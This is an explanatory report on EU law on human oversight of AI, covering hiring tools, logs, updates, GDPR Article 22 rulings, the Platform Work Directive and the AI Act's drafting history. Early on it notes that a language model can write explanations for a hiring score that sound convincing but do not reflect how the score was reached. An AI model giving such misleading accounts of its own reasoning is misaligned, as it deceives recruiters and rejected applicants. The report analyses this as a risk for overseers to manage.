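A supervisor at the supermarket depends on what the software company explains, and the software company depends on the supplier of the language model. Under the AI Act, that supplier must give documentation to the companies that build on its model, but Punzi and colleagues point out that this covers only high-level information about the model, its development and its data. The supplier is required to provide the fuller technical documentation, including the reasons for its main design choices, only to the EU's AI Office and national authorities.

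The software company must still show that the hiring tool complies with the Act. It can ask for more information in its contract with the supplier, and Article 25(4) requires the two to agree in writing on the necessary information and technical access. But a small software company has little bargaining power against a large AI developer, and the supplier may withhold information by claiming it is a trade secret. The Act provides for the AI Office to recommend voluntary model terms for such agreements, but Punzi and colleagues report that it hasn't yet published any.

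This lack of information can mislead the recruiter. Suppose the tool gives an applicant a low score and adds that they "lack leadership experience". If a language model wrote the explanation, it may sound convincing without reflecting how the tool reached the score. Punzi and colleagues warn that such explanations may be unreliable and ask providers how they deal with this. A recruiter who checks only whether the explanation sounds reasonable will miss many errors.

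The supermarket can still test the tool from outside. It could submit pairs of CVs that are identical except for the applicant's name or age and compare the scores, or have a recruiter read a random sample of low-ranked applications. These tests can reveal a bias without explaining it. They also detect only the problems someone thought to look for, so they don't fully replace information from the supplier.

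Dainow and Brey hold an organisation responsible for the ethical state of any AI system it uses, even if someone else built it. They suggest that buyers ask the vendor to explain the developer's oversight mechanisms and show samples of its documentation. The best time to do this is before signing the contract, when the buyer can still choose another product.

### Monitoring after the sale

The supermarket and the software company must both monitor the tool, and each can see things the other can't. The supermarket's recruiters meet applicants and hear complaints, while the software company can compare results across all its customers. Article 72 requires the company to do this in some form as part of "post-market monitoring", the collection and analysis of data about how a system performs in use.

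Suppose 200 employers use the tool, which rejects 80% of applicants. Each employer has ten applicants over 55, and the tool rejects nine of them. A single employer would expect eight rejections, so one more could easily be chance. Across all the employers, however, the tool has rejected 1,800 of 2,000 older applicants when 1,600 would be expected. Chance can't plausibly explain that difference, but the provider will see it only if the employers share their results and the applicants' ages. Punzi and colleagues ask how the two sides divide responsibility for collecting and analysing such data.

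They also ask what happens after a warning, including who hears about it first and whether the software stops making new decisions until a person has reviewed the problem. Dainow and Brey add that applicants and other affected people need a way to report concerns. They caution against assuming that whoever managed ethical compliance during development is the right person to manage it once the system is in use.

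Logs are the main record of this stage. The deployer must keep them for at least six months, according to INNOQ's *Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. Six months is short for a hiring tool. If the supermarket reviews its hiring once a year and discovers in December that something went wrong in March, it may have deleted the logs that would identify the people affected. The supermarket would be wise to keep them longer, as far as data protection law permits.

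### What a log can't show

Even a complete log may not show whether a recruiter had the authority and time to stop a wrongful rejection. For example, it might show that the tool ranked an applicant 310th at 14:02, that the system sent a rejection a second later, and that the employer's settings permitted this.

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) develops this point into a general criterion for yes-or-no questions about specific events, such as whether a human was able to intervene. To answer such a question, a record must link the recorded events to the relevant legal category and include the relationship on which the answer depends. Here, the record would have to identify the rejection as a decision subject to human oversight and show that a particular recruiter had the power to override it during a particular period.

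A better log might therefore record that the software held 360 rejections from 14:10 until 18:00 and showed them to a named recruiter who had authority to cancel them. An investigator could then work out that the recruiter had about 38 seconds for each, but would still have to judge whether that was enough.

Janssen doesn't claim that such a record proves effective oversight. The recruiter may have been away from their desk, or the company may have falsified the entries. Making a log tamper-proof shows that nobody altered the entries but adds no information to them. Janssen also predicts that recording more events of the same kind will help less and less.

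The argument is close to a truism, because no one can use a record to answer a question about facts it leaves out. Janssen concedes that the criterion may be trivial if companies' records already contain the necessary information. A planned experiment would give experts either a plain action log, a log that also traces how information moved between events, or a record with both the legal categories and the relationships. If experts with the plain log did as well on questions about relationships as those with the full record, the criterion would be false or trivial in that setting. Janssen has not yet reported results.

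The criterion is still useful for designing logs, because the AI Act is not very specific about their contents. For remote biometric identification, Article 12 requires logs to identify the people who verified a match. It sets no comparable minimum for hiring tools. Punzi and colleagues ask questions that would fill part of the gap: how the system records overrides and reversals, and how the deployer can show how much time passed between the first sign of a risk and the decision to suspend the tool.

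### When an update changes the tool

Supervisors learn how a particular version of a system behaves, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. Suppose the tool rejects applicants who score below 60, and the supermarket has trained its recruiters to review everyone between 55 and 65 by hand, usually about 60 of 400 applicants. The model's supplier then releases a new version that gives more extreme scores, so the recruiters, following their training, review only 15 people. Some of the other 45 are still borderline, but the tool now scores them at 40 and rejects them automatically.

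No one at the supermarket has done anything wrong, and the change may look like an improvement because the tool's output seems more certain. The software company may not have chosen the update either. Punzi and colleagues list model updates outside the provider's control among the risks of building on another company's model.

The High-Level Expert Group on AI asks whether the company has a mechanism to decide when a changed system needs a new review of its robustness and safety. The AI Act requires the provider to assess the tool again after a "substantial" modification, which is one that the provider didn't plan for in the original conformity assessment and that affects the tool's compliance or changes its intended purpose. Punzi and colleagues suggest that replacing the underlying model with a new version could count as substantial, while a change that keeps accuracy and fairness within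 the approved limits might not.

An update could stay within those limits and still undermine the recruiters' work, as in the supermarket. It arguably affects compliance with Article 14, because the recruiters can no longer interpret the scores correctly. A provider that tracks only accuracy and fairness is unlikely to notice this, so it should also run the same CVs through the old and new versions, compare the scores, and tell its customers what has changed before they start using the new version. Recruiters may then need new training or a different score range for manual review.

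The deployer can change the system as well. Punzi and colleagues give the example of an employer that uses a tool designed for engineers to screen executives. The software is the same, but its tests are now weak evidence of how well it works. According to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, the Act sometimes treats a deployer that modifies a system as its provider, with the provider's duties. An employer should therefore ask the software company before using a tool for a new purpose.

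### Suspension, withdrawal and recall

If the supermarket has reason to think that the tool poses a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend its use and inform the provider and others. Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024) lists this among the deployer's main duties under Article 26. The supermarket doesn't have to find the cause first, which is sensible because it often can't examine how the tool works.

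The provider has to deal with the fault for all its customers. Its options under Article 20 include withdrawal and recall. The Act defines withdrawal as preventing a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, so it protects future customers but leaves the tool running at the supermarket. A recall aims to get the system back from deployers, take it out of service or disable it. The software company can disable the tool for everyone within minutes if it runs on the company's own servers, but if customers have installed it on their own computers, a recall depends on their cooperation.

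A sudden shutdown leaves some applications half-processed. Punzi and colleagues ask what happens to the cases a system handled before it was halted. Correcting the tool doesn't reverse its past rejections, so the supermarket would have to find those applications and have somebody reassess them.

The operational guidance contains little about the planned end of a system's life. SHERPA's development phases end with deployment, which includes a plan for monitoring and maintenance. The full project report, *Guidelines for the development and use of SIS* (2019), by Brey, Lundgren and colleagues, adds six phases for organisations that use AI, the last of which is monitoring, evaluation and improvement. Dainow and Brey mention decommissioning only when discussing the environmental impact of AI built into physical devices.

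Yet people can challenge a tool's decisions after the employer has stopped using it. Under Article 18, the provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years after putting the system on the market, but it need not keep a working copy. Before the contract ends, the supermarket should therefore agree with the software company on who will keep the last version and the logs, for how long, and who will answer complaints. It also needs recruiters who can still assess 400 applications without the tool.

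## Human review at the request of the person affected

Often a wrongly rejected job applicant has to ask for a review before the error is corrected, because the employer may not know the decision was wrong. This can happen even if the employer has kept its old software, its logs and a recruiter who can assess CVs without AI.

To get a correction or compensation, the applicant must learn that a system was involved, obtain the reasons for the decision, reach someone with the power to change it, and contest it. Failure at an early step usually ends the attempt. An applicant who doesn't know that software ranked them won't ask how, and one who never gets the reasons can only guess what to dispute.

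### What Parliament asked for in 2020

In the legal affairs committee's text of the European Parliament's 2020 resolution, paragraph 18 says consumers should be told that an algorithmic system exists, the reasoning behind it and how it may affect them. They should also be told how to reach a human who can decide, and how the system's decisions can be "meaningfully contested and corrected". Paragraph 35 calls on member states to provide affordable and independent procedures that guarantee "an impartial human review" whenever someone claims an algorithmic system has violated their rights. Under paragraph 36, anyone should be able to seek redress for a decision a system made to their detriment in breach of EU or national law.

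Impartiality is the hardest of these demands to meet. A bank employee who reviews the bank's refusal is human but not impartial. Member states would probably have needed an ombudsman or a tribunal, at least for complaints that the bank had already rejected.

The draft regulation attached to the resolution offered less. Its Article 13 gave people a right to seek redress for injury or harm, but only if a high-risk technology caused it in breach of the law. The article did not mention human review. If a system met every legal requirement and still wrongly refused someone a loan, Article 13 would not have given them a right to redress.

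### When human involvement counts

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has been binding since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

A company may automate such a decision only if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

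Under Article 22, a person must take part before the decision is made unless an exception applies. If the company relies on the contract or consent exception, a person must be available afterwards to anyone who asks.

Baum and Laux note that lawyers widely read the word "solely" as requiring a human in the loop. The EU's data protection authorities set a stricter test in guidance from 2018. Human involvement counts only if it is more than token. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The guidance does not bind the courts, but a Dutch court has since applied a similar test.

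### The Uber and Ola rulings

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided several cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In one, drivers from Britain and Portugal had lost access to Uber's app after the company accused them of fraud, for example by using software to manipulate the app. The drivers argued that a computer had in effect dismissed them.

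Uber replied that its software only flagged suspicious behaviour. Uber said a specialist team in Kraków then investigated, and at least two employees had to agree before the company permanently deactivated an account. A lower court had accepted this explanation in 2021.

The Court of Appeal, however, held that Uber had failed to show that its employees' role was much more than symbolic. Uber had not explained what qualifications or knowledge these employees had. The drivers had received largely standard messages, and nobody at Uber had spoken to them in person about the accusations.

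The court found that Uber, the only party with the evidence, had not shown what the employees did, though it did not find that they never opened the files. A company that wants to rely on human involvement therefore needs records of what its reviewers looked at, for how long, and how often they disagreed with the software.

The Ola case was mainly about pay and access to work. Ola's software estimated how likely each driver was to commit fraud, and it deducted money for trips it classified as invalid. Ola denied making automated decisions covered by Article 22. The court disagreed and ordered the company to explain how the systems worked. In another of the Uber cases, the court reached the same conclusion about the software that allocated rides and set prices.

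The drivers won mostly information, and even that came slowly. In October 2023, about three years after the first drivers went to court, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties because the company had still not properly explained some of the deactivations.

### When a score decides

Human involvement is harder to judge when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), a woman in Germany could not get a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender a poor score for her. When she asked how it had reached the score, SCHUFA described its method in general terms and refused to go further, citing trade secrets. It also argued that it made no decisions, because the lender decided whom to lend to.

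In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, nobody would be accountable for the score. Article 22 would not cover SCHUFA, which refused no loans, and the lender that refused them could not explain a calculation it had never seen. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the person affected invokes it.

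After this ruling, a company can't rely on a human at the end of the process if the result was settled earlier. The same reasoning might cover a hiring tool if the recruiter reads only the highest-ranked applications, because the ranking decided the outcome for everyone else. The court did not specify how heavily a lender must rely on a score before the score counts as a decision, so companies and regulators will keep arguing about, for example, cases where staff depart from the score one time in five.

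### Reasons that a person can use

Under the GDPR, someone subject to a solely automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment rated her as too great a risk.

In February 2025, the court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she could not understand the result from either. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

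This kind of explanation is practical. Suppose the credit agency tells a customer that it would have approved her if she had lived at her address for two years instead of three months. If she has actually lived there for six years, she knows what is wrong and what to send as proof. The explanation is less useful if the data is correct but the rule is unfair, because she learns what counted against her but not whether it should have.

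If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides whether the person's interest in an explanation outweighs the company's interest in secrecy.

These rights leave a gap when a human makes the decision with help from an AI system. The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap, because it applies even if an official signs the decision. But it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and it doesn't entitle anyone to have their case reviewed. People also probably can't make much use of it before the high-risk rules take effect in December 2027.

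### The Platform Work Directive

The clearest European rule on reversing an automated decision is in a labour law, the Platform Work Directive (European Parliament and Council, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, 2024). It covers people who find work through apps, such as those for food delivery and taxi rides. About 43 million people in the EU do this kind of work, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026).

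The Directive applies to systems that "take or support" decisions by electronic means, so a platform can't avoid it by adding a human at the end of the process. It also covers systems that don't use AI, such as a fixed rule that suspends every courier with a rating below 4.2. Such a rule would probably fall outside the AI Act.

Under Article 10(5), a human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any decision of equivalent detriment. For the other steps, the platform owes the worker the following:

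| Step | What the platform must provide | When |
|---|---|---|
| Learning that a system is used | Written information on the kinds of decision it takes or supports, the main factors and their relative weight, and the grounds for suspending an account | By the first working day |
| Obtaining reasons | An explanation of any decision; written reasons for suspensions, refused payments and other serious decisions | Explanation without undue delay; written reasons by the day the decision takes effect |
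| Reaching a person | A trained contact person with whom to discuss the facts and reasons | No fixed time |
| Contesting | A precise and substantiated written reply to a request for review | Within two weeks of receiving the request |
| Correction | Rectification of a decision that infringes the worker's rights or, if that is impossible, adequate compensation | Rectification within two weeks of the decision |

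This is much more specific than the GDPR, under which a company normally has a month to respond to a request and can extend the deadline by two more months. A worker's representative can also request the review, which helps couriers who don't speak the local language well.

The Directive falls short of what Parliament asked for in 2020. The contact person must have the authority to discuss and clarify a decision, which doesn't necessarily include the authority to change it. Article 11 is headed "Human review", but its text doesn't expressly require that a human carry out the review, or that the reviewer be someone other than the person who took the decision. Article 10(5) sets no standard for the human who suspends an account, so a platform might argue that an employee who confirms 200 suspensions an hour satisfies it. The Amsterdam court's reasoning suggests a good answer to that argument,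 but the court was interpreting a different law.

Article 10(2) offers better protection. It requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee these systems and to give them the authority to override automated decisions. Platforms may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. Without this protection, the safest course for overseers would be to agree with the software, since reinstating 50 couriers costs the company money if ten of them turn out to have been cheating.

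Article 11 also excludes "business users". The term comes from a 2019 regulation on online platforms and roughly means people who offer goods or services to consumers through an online intermediary in a commercial or professional capacity. A self-employed cleaner who sets her own prices and finds clients through an app could be one. She would still have the right to have a human decide on her suspension, but without the two-week deadlines. The 2019 regulation gives her a statement of reasons and a complaints procedure, but it does not place the same duty to rectify on the platform.

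### Two deadlines that don't match

In Article 11, the European Parliament and Council require the platform to reply within two weeks of receiving the request, but to rectify an infringing decision within two weeks of adopting that decision.

Suppose a platform suspends a courier on 1 March for deliveries that someone else made using her account. She spends ten days finding her papers and asks for a review on 11 March. The platform has until 25 March to reply. But if the suspension infringed her rights, the platform should have lifted it by 15 March, ten days before its reply is due.

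Read literally, this means platforms can't safely wait for complaints and have to check their own suspensions within two weeks. A platform that misses the deadline can still reactivate the account, so its case would be weak if it argued that rectification was no longer possible and offered money instead. National legislators could prevent this dispute by adding a short deadline that runs from the reply, since the Directive lets them adopt rules more favourable to workers.

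The duty to rectify also applies only if the decision infringes the worker's rights, and a decision can be mistaken without doing so. If a contract lets the platform suspend anyone it reasonably suspects of fraud, suspending a courier on a reasonable but false suspicion may not infringe her rights. She can still ask for a review and will probably get her account back, but the platform may not be obliged to restore it within two weeks.

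The Directive also doesn't specify whether the platform must annul the suspension from the start or only lift it for the future. If the courier returns after 24 days, she has lost 24 days' income, but Article 11 mentions compensation only where rectification is impossible. Article 18 gives workers a right to redress, including compensation, but only for infringements of their rights under the Directive. If the platform followed the Directive's procedures but got the facts wrong, she may have to claim her lost income under national contract law.

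The courier may also get worse shifts after her account is restored if the system treats her wrongful suspension as absence. Simet and Bacciarelli describe a 2020 ruling in which a court in Bologna found that Deliveroo's system had unlawfully reduced access to shifts for riders who missed work, even when they were ill or on strike. Full rectification would have to correct the courier's record as well as restore her account.

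### How far the member states had got

The deadline for putting the Directive into national law was 2 December 2026. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met it, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026), an article based on a survey by the news site EUobserver. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published work plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had put parts of the Directive into law.

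Simet and Bacciarelli, who wrote a day before the deadline and did not count Lithuania, found that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) report in *Employees without Employers* that Germany's upper house had recently asked the government for one. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* that unions fear some countries will use the new laws to weaken existing protection, although the Directive prohibits using it as a reason to do so.

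On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The Commission can also take late states to the Court of Justice, which last year fined Germany €34 million for its delay over a whistle-blower directive.

Until then, most platform workers can't use the new deadlines, because a directive does not by itself place duties on private companies. A courier in Berlin, for example, can't go to court under the Directive alone to demand a reply within two weeks, but she can still rely on the GDPR.

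### Errors made in bulk

Even where these rights apply, it is unclear how much they can achieve against a system that repeats the same mistake thousands of times. Simet and Bacciarelli argue that workers should not have to win their rights "one lawsuit at a time".

If a system wrongly refuses 1,000 people a loan or a job, and 80% of those remaining succeed at each of the five steps from learning about the system to receiving a correction, only 328 get a correction. If half succeed at each step, only 31 do. People with little time, money or confidence in official language probably drop out first, and they may be the ones who needed the loan or the job most.

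Each complainant sees only their own case, and a reviewer who looks at that case alone may find the decision defensible and miss a pattern, such as a hiring tool's bias against older applicants.

Yet individual review does correct many errors. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a survey of platform workers in Texas by the campaign group Human Rights Watch, in which nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of these were later cleared, or roughly one in seven of everyone surveyed. These workers are outside the EU, and the figures are self-reported. The figures also support the critics, since fixing a system that wrongly accuses so many people matters more than giving them a way to appeal.

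Defenders of the European approach reply that individuals don't have to act alone. The 2020 resolution paired human review with representative actions, in which an organisation sues on behalf of many consumers, and asked for consumer groups to be funded to help people bring claims. Under the Platform Work Directive, unions and other bodies with a legitimate interest can bring proceedings for one or more workers, and courts can order a platform to hand over evidence, even if it is confidential. Data protection authorities can impose fines up to the GDPR's maximum of €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

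CNIL, France's data protection authority, describes a second Uber case in *Automated decisions* (2026). In 2020, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association, complained to CNIL on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The case passed to the Dutch authority because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. In August 2026, about six years after the complaint, the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000. It found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's systems, without any human involvement, had suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low.

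Uber has appealed. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually short (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also called the fine disproportionate because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, reports in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* that Uber has stopped the practices. Other platforms now have a strong reason to check their own. If the finding survives the appeal, the regulator will have achieved what 171 separate complaints could hardly have achieved. But this took six years, and the fine goes to the state, so a driver who lost a month's income in 2019 gets nothing from it. Sterling reports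 that PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group, is preparing a class action to seek compensation for drivers.

Collective action therefore fills only part of the gap. It can stop a faulty system and deter other companies from using one, but it is too slow for someone who can't pay this month's rent and needs a quick individual review. The two would work better together if one successful complaint led the company to look for other people with the same problem. The Platform Work Directive requires only part of this. When a platform finds that a decision infringed someone's rights, it must take steps to avoid such decisions in the future, if appropriate by changing the system or ceasing to use it, but it doesn't have to reopen similar past decisions. If the courier's suspension came from a fault that also affected 300 others, the platform must repair the fault, but the 300 have to complain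 themselves or find a union to do it for them.

### Proposed changes to Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR, including Article 22, as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The proposal would replace the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with a list of the situations in which companies may make one. The three exceptions would stay much the same, except that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

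At present, a customer can object that a lender doesn't need to automate its decisions because its staff could assess the applications. The proposal would remove that objection. Supporters can point out that it would give companies more certainty and that people would keep the right to human intervention, to express their view and to contest the result. But for more people, human involvement would come only after the decision and only on request, so they would depend more on a procedure that many never complete.

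The proposal is not yet law. The EU's member states agreed their negotiating position on the package on 21 October 2026, as announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They will take it into negotiations with the European Parliament and the Commission, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Members of the Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR changes, according to the *Data Privacy Ranking* by GDPR-OMNIBUS, a website that campaigns for stronger privacy rules. The existing Article 22 and the court rulings on it continue to apply until the new text takes effect.

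## From ethics guidelines to the AI Act

While courts and labour lawmakers worked out when a person can demand human review, other European institutions were deciding what supervisors must be able to do with an AI system. Seven years passed between a resolution on robots and Article 14 of the AI Act. Each text along the way included some way to override and stop the system. Reversibility was dropped in 2018, restored in 2020 and included in the Act in a narrower form.

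### Who wrote the texts

The European Parliament's legal affairs committee drafted the 2017 robotics resolution on Parliament's own initiative. The usual figure for the plenary vote is 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions, but Parliament's summary of the procedure records 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions.

The European Commission did not propose the directive that Parliament had requested. In April 2018, after the European Council invited it to put forward a European approach to AI, the Commission published a strategy that included new ethical guidance and a review of existing law. In June it set up the High-Level Expert Group and gave the group nine months to write the guidelines. The group also had to advise EU institutions and governments on policy and investment.

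The 52 experts worked by consensus and would have voted only if that failed. As a result, Smuha explains, no group of stakeholders could impose its views on the others. Any member could refuse to sign and write a dissent, but nobody did. According to the first page of the guidelines, however, members do not necessarily agree with every statement in them. Consensus gave companies and consumer groups equal power to withhold agreement, but it also left no public record of who objected to what.

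Parliament's legal affairs committee took the initiative again in 2020 and this time attached a complete draft regulation. Parliament adopted it by 559 votes to 44, with 88 abstentions.

The AI Act began as a Commission proposal in April 2021. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then negotiated the final wording. Parliament approved it in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council followed in May.

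### From the draft guidelines to the final ones

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 18 December 2018. The draft listed ten requirements in alphabetical order to stress that they were equally important. The fourth was "Governance of AI Autonomy (Human oversight)", and respect for human autonomy was a separate requirement.

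The draft based its approach to oversight on the machine's autonomy. A footnote set out five levels of autonomy, from a program with fixed responses to a machine that would have to understand rules and conventions. Other things being equal, a more autonomous system needed more testing and stricter governance.

The final guidelines of April 2019 require more testing when humans can exercise less oversight, whereas the draft based the amount of testing on the system's autonomy. Suppose a hospital system only recommends operations, but its reasoning is too opaque for surgeons to judge its recommendations. The draft would have allowed fairly light testing because the system has little autonomy. The final rule requires a lot of testing because the surgeons can't oversee the system properly. The final rule is better here, since a system whose advice nobody can check may do as much damage as one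 that acts alone.

The experts also changed the wording on overrides. The draft said that a user, particularly at work, should be "allowed to deviate" from what the system chose or recommended, while the final guidelines refer to the ability to override a decision. Permission comes from an employer, but ability also depends on how the system is designed. An employee needs both to overrule the software. The AI Act later addressed the controls in Article 14 and the authority of the person overseeing the system in Article 26.

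The final guidelines introduced three oversight arrangements, human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command, and combined human agency and oversight in the first of their seven requirements. They also required that public enforcers be able to exercise oversight in line with their mandate. Their questions for developers included one about a stop button or a procedure for safely aborting an operation, and Article 14 of the AI Act later used similar wording.

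Neither version required reversibility. The draft came closest in a passage on technical methods, which called for a fail-safe shutdown and a way to resume operation after a forced shutdown. But restarting a system does not necessarily undo earlier changes, such as those an attacker made to its database.

Under accountability, the draft gave the example of a system that misreads a claim for medicine and wrongly refuses to reimburse it. The draft suggested that money could compensate for the error. The simplest remedy would be to reverse the refusal and pay the claim, but the draft did not describe the remedy as a reversal.

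Between the two versions, more than 500 people commented in a six-week consultation, and representatives of the member states gave their views in January 2019. According to Smuha, the hardest dispute was over the risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning machines that could learn any intellectual task a human can. The experts argued about it until the last hour of their last meeting.

Many commenters also complained that the draft guidelines confused ethics with law, a complaint that affected how people would read the oversight requirement. Some suspected "ethics-washing", in which companies sign up to principles to avoid regulation. A small legal task force went through the text to separate ethics from law. The final version treats obeying the law as a separate condition of trustworthy AI, alongside ethics and robustness, and restates that the guidelines do not replace regulation.

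The group had also wanted to test its list of questions on a few real uses before publishing it but ran out of time, so it published the question about a stop button before anyone had tried it in practice.

As the group's coordinator, Smuha defends its work, so the account is more reliable on procedure than on how good the result was.

### Turning guidance into law

In June 2019 the same experts recommended that the EU consider binding duties, including oversight before use, for AI systems that could significantly affect people's lives. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's incoming president, promised to propose legislation within her first 100 days in office. The Commission published a white paper in that time but did not propose legislation until nearly 17 months into her term.

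The white paper of February 2020 gave examples of what a legal duty of oversight might involve. Only a human might be allowed to reject an application for social security benefits. Software might be allowed to reject a credit card application, provided a human could review the decision afterwards. A driverless car might need a stop button.

The Act is weaker than the first of these examples. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system that decides on benefits, but it does not require a person to make the rejections. Its only rule that a person must confirm an output before anyone acts on it concerns remote biometric identification.

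The table compares the main clauses.

| Text | Override | Stop | Undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament's resolution, February 2017 | Human control at all times | Kill switches | Undo the last action or a sequence of actions |
| Experts' draft, December 2018 | Users may deviate from a recommendation | Fail-safe shutdown | No requirement |
| Experts' guidelines, April 2019 | Ability to override a decision | Stop button, as a question for developers | No requirement |
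| Parliament's draft regulation, October 2020 | Regain full control when needed | Alter or halt the technology | Return to an earlier state with safe functions |
| Commission's proposal, April 2021 | Disregard or override an output | Stop button or similar procedure | Reverse an output |
| AI Act, June 2024 | Same as the proposal | Same, but ending in a safe state | Same as the proposal |

The Commission's proposal already included the power to "disregard, override or reverse" an output. The negotiators kept that wording but changed much of the text around it.

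Some changes made the duty more realistic. The proposal required supervisors to be able to "fully understand" a system's capacities and limitations, which even its developers may not be able to do. The Act requires them to be able to "properly understand" the relevant ones. Oversight must also be commensurate with the risks, the context of use and the system's level of autonomy, a criterion the experts had dropped after their 2018 draft.

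Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023 provided for halting a system in a safe state, with an exception for cases where human interference would increase the risk. The final Act kept the safe-state wording but dropped the exception, so a provider whose system is more dangerous when people interfere has to rely on the general words "as appropriate and proportionate".

For biometric identification, the proposal required two people to confirm a match. Parliament wanted them to have the necessary competence, training and authority. The Council wanted them to check separately, but with an exception to the requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The Act includes all of these changes. The negotiators also added to the proposal a duty on deployers to choose competent supervisors.

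### The missing return to an earlier state

In 2020, Parliament demanded that a faulty system be able to return to an earlier, safe state. Article 14 has no direct equivalent, but two other articles cover part of this demand.

If a welfare office's AI fraud-detection software starts flagging everyone with a foreign bank account after an update, Article 14 of the AI Act requires that staff be able to reverse the flags and bring the software to a safe halt. Halting it prevents further wrong flags but also leaves the office without a tool that worked well the month before.

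Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires the software to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Providers may achieve this through technical redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans". An earlier version kept ready for use would be one such backup, but providers may choose another method.

Under Article 20, on corrective action, the provider chooses how to deal with a system that does not comply with the Act. The negotiators added disabling the system to the options in the Commission's proposal, which brings the article a little closer to Parliament's 2020 draft. But a welfare office using the system has no right under any of these articles to demand an earlier version.

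The omission probably reflects the Act's use of EU product-safety law as its model. Manufacturers repair or recall a dangerous kettle, since returning it to an earlier state makes no sense. With software, updates often introduce the faults, and earlier versions can still exist.

### The 2026 postponement

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, has been in force since 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI built into products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

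The lawmakers delayed the duties mainly because standards and guidance were late. Member states had also been slow to set up enforcement authorities. The lawmakers argued that keeping the old dates would have raised companies' costs too much. The Commission had proposed that the duties begin once it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, with the new dates as the latest possible start. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates, which are easier to plan for but mean the duties will begin even if the standards are late again.

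Digital rights groups attacked the wider package as a retreat from existing protection. The most direct objection to the delay is that the people affected by AI systems, rather than the companies, bear the consequences of late standards. A better standard in 2028 does not help an applicant whom a hiring tool wrongly rejects in 2027. Providers can also comply without a standard, and the Act already allowed the Commission to write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies failed to deliver. But without the delay, a small company that had to guess what Article 14 required might have built the wrong controls and then paid to replace them. William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems* calls the official justification defensible but the signal to companies mixed.

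The delay will also have effects after 2027, because systems already on the market are largely exempt. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), stand-alone systems that companies place on the market before 2 December 2027 must comply only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The European Parliament and Council explain in a recital that one unit is enough to qualify for the exemption. If a company lawfully sells a single copy of a hiring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling identical copies in 2030 without meeting the oversight requirements. Frequent updates will probably end the exemption for many AI systems. But the rule also gives providers a reason not to change an old design, since a major redesign of its override controls could make the system subject to every other duty as well.

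### Changes around the oversight article

The 2026 regulation affects where Article 14 applies but does not amend its text. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that the underlying duties on high-risk systems remain the same.

The biggest change is that the AI Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to machinery, which includes most factory robots, even though the European debate about oversight and reversibility began with robots. Instead, the Commission must write corresponding requirements into the separate EU regulation on machinery, and these should apply by 2 August 2028. The lawmakers want protection consistent with the AI Act, so the robots should still end up with similar oversight.

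For AI in other products, such as medical devices and toys, the Commission may limit specific requirements in Articles 9 to 15, including human oversight, but only if the law on those products gives equivalent or better protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify when these limits apply.

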